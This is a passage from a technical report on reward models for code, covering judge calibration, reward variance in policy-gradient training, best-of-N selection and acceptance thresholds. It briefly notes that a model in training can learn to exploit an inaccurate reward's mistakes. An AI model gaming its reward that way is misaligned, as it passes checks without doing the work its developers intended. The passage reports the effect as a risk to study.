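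| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with the poorly calibrated judge gives scores 8 to 16 points lower than training with SWE-RM alone. That judge also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 runs, all by Claude and from one source, so these results again can't isolate the effect of calibration. They do show how much performance a developer risks losing by choosing a training reward on its selection results alone.

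### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Even a judge that orders every pair correctly can be a poor reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low *reward variance*. Reward variance is the average squared distance between a reward and the mean reward, over the answers that the model in training is likely to write for a given task.

Suppose a model writes candidates A and B equally often. One judge scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. Both have perfect preference accuracy. But policy-gradient training strengthens answers that score above the average and weakens those below it, so when all the scores are nearly equal, the pushes nearly cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional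 to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the other factors held fixed. Variance 1,600 times smaller, as in the example, makes this minimum about 12 times longer. The bound applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the judge's own scores.

Another theorem covers a simplified model with a separate parameter for each possible answer. Training this model with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow, while training it with a judge that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if that judge scores one good answer far above all the others. The best judge also depends on the model being trained. For example, a judge that clearly separates two sophisticated algorithms is of little use to a model that never writes either.

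The experiments used chat data, not code. Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each of six other rewards. Five were ordinary reward models that correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers. The sixth kept ArmoRM's order but squeezed the scores together, so it was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. It raised true quality more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Six rewards are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the negative one partly reflects the deliberately squeezed reward.

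High variance does not make up for inaccuracy. In a comparison of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Inaccurate rewards can also seem to work early in training, then do harm once the model being trained has learned to exploit their mistakes.

These results probably apply less directly to CodeScaler and SWE-RM, whose training divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. The main experiments used RLOO, which does not do this. The division makes rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same training signal as 0.9 and 0.1, but equal rewards remain equal.

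Best-of-N selection doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for it.

### Choosing a measure for each use

| Use | What to measure | Evidence that it predicts the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one program | Share of tasks solved by best-of-N, with the intended writing model and N | Direct, since the measure is the outcome |
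| Passing a shortlist to tests | Share of tasks with a correct program on the shortlist | Direct for finding a correct program, but the tests must still recognise it |
| Rewarding a model in training | Accuracy and spread of scores within each task, on the model's own programs, followed by a short training run | Shum and colleagues for software agents, with training data also varying; Razin and colleagues for chat |
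| Accepting or rejecting single programs | Error rates at the chosen pass mark, and calibration | An argument, but no measured outcome |

In tests of reward models for training, the choice of programs matters as much as the choice of measure. Of the five ordinary reward models in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the one with the highest accuracy on a standard set of answers had the lowest accuracy on answers from the model being trained. Reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training. Preference accuracy on a fixed set of human-written programs can have the same problem.

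Paul and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge's reranking performance predicts its usefulness in training. The two software-agent judges are a counterexample, because they had matching selection gains but differed in training. The smaller CodeScaler models are another, since they were better than Skywork only in training. It is reasonable to reject a judge that reranks poorly, but one that reranks well still has to be tested in a training run.

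Filtering has the least evidence. Shum and colleagues observe that a clear separation between successful and failed runs makes a reliable acceptance threshold possible, but they don't test one. AUC alone can't set the threshold, because the share of accepted programs that are correct also depends on the share that were correct before filtering. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. If half of the programs are correct, 90% of those it accepts will be correct. If only one in ten is correct, only 50% will be. A developer should therefore measure the error rates on a sample of the programs that need filtering, and repeat the check when the model writing the programs or the difficulty of the tasks changes.
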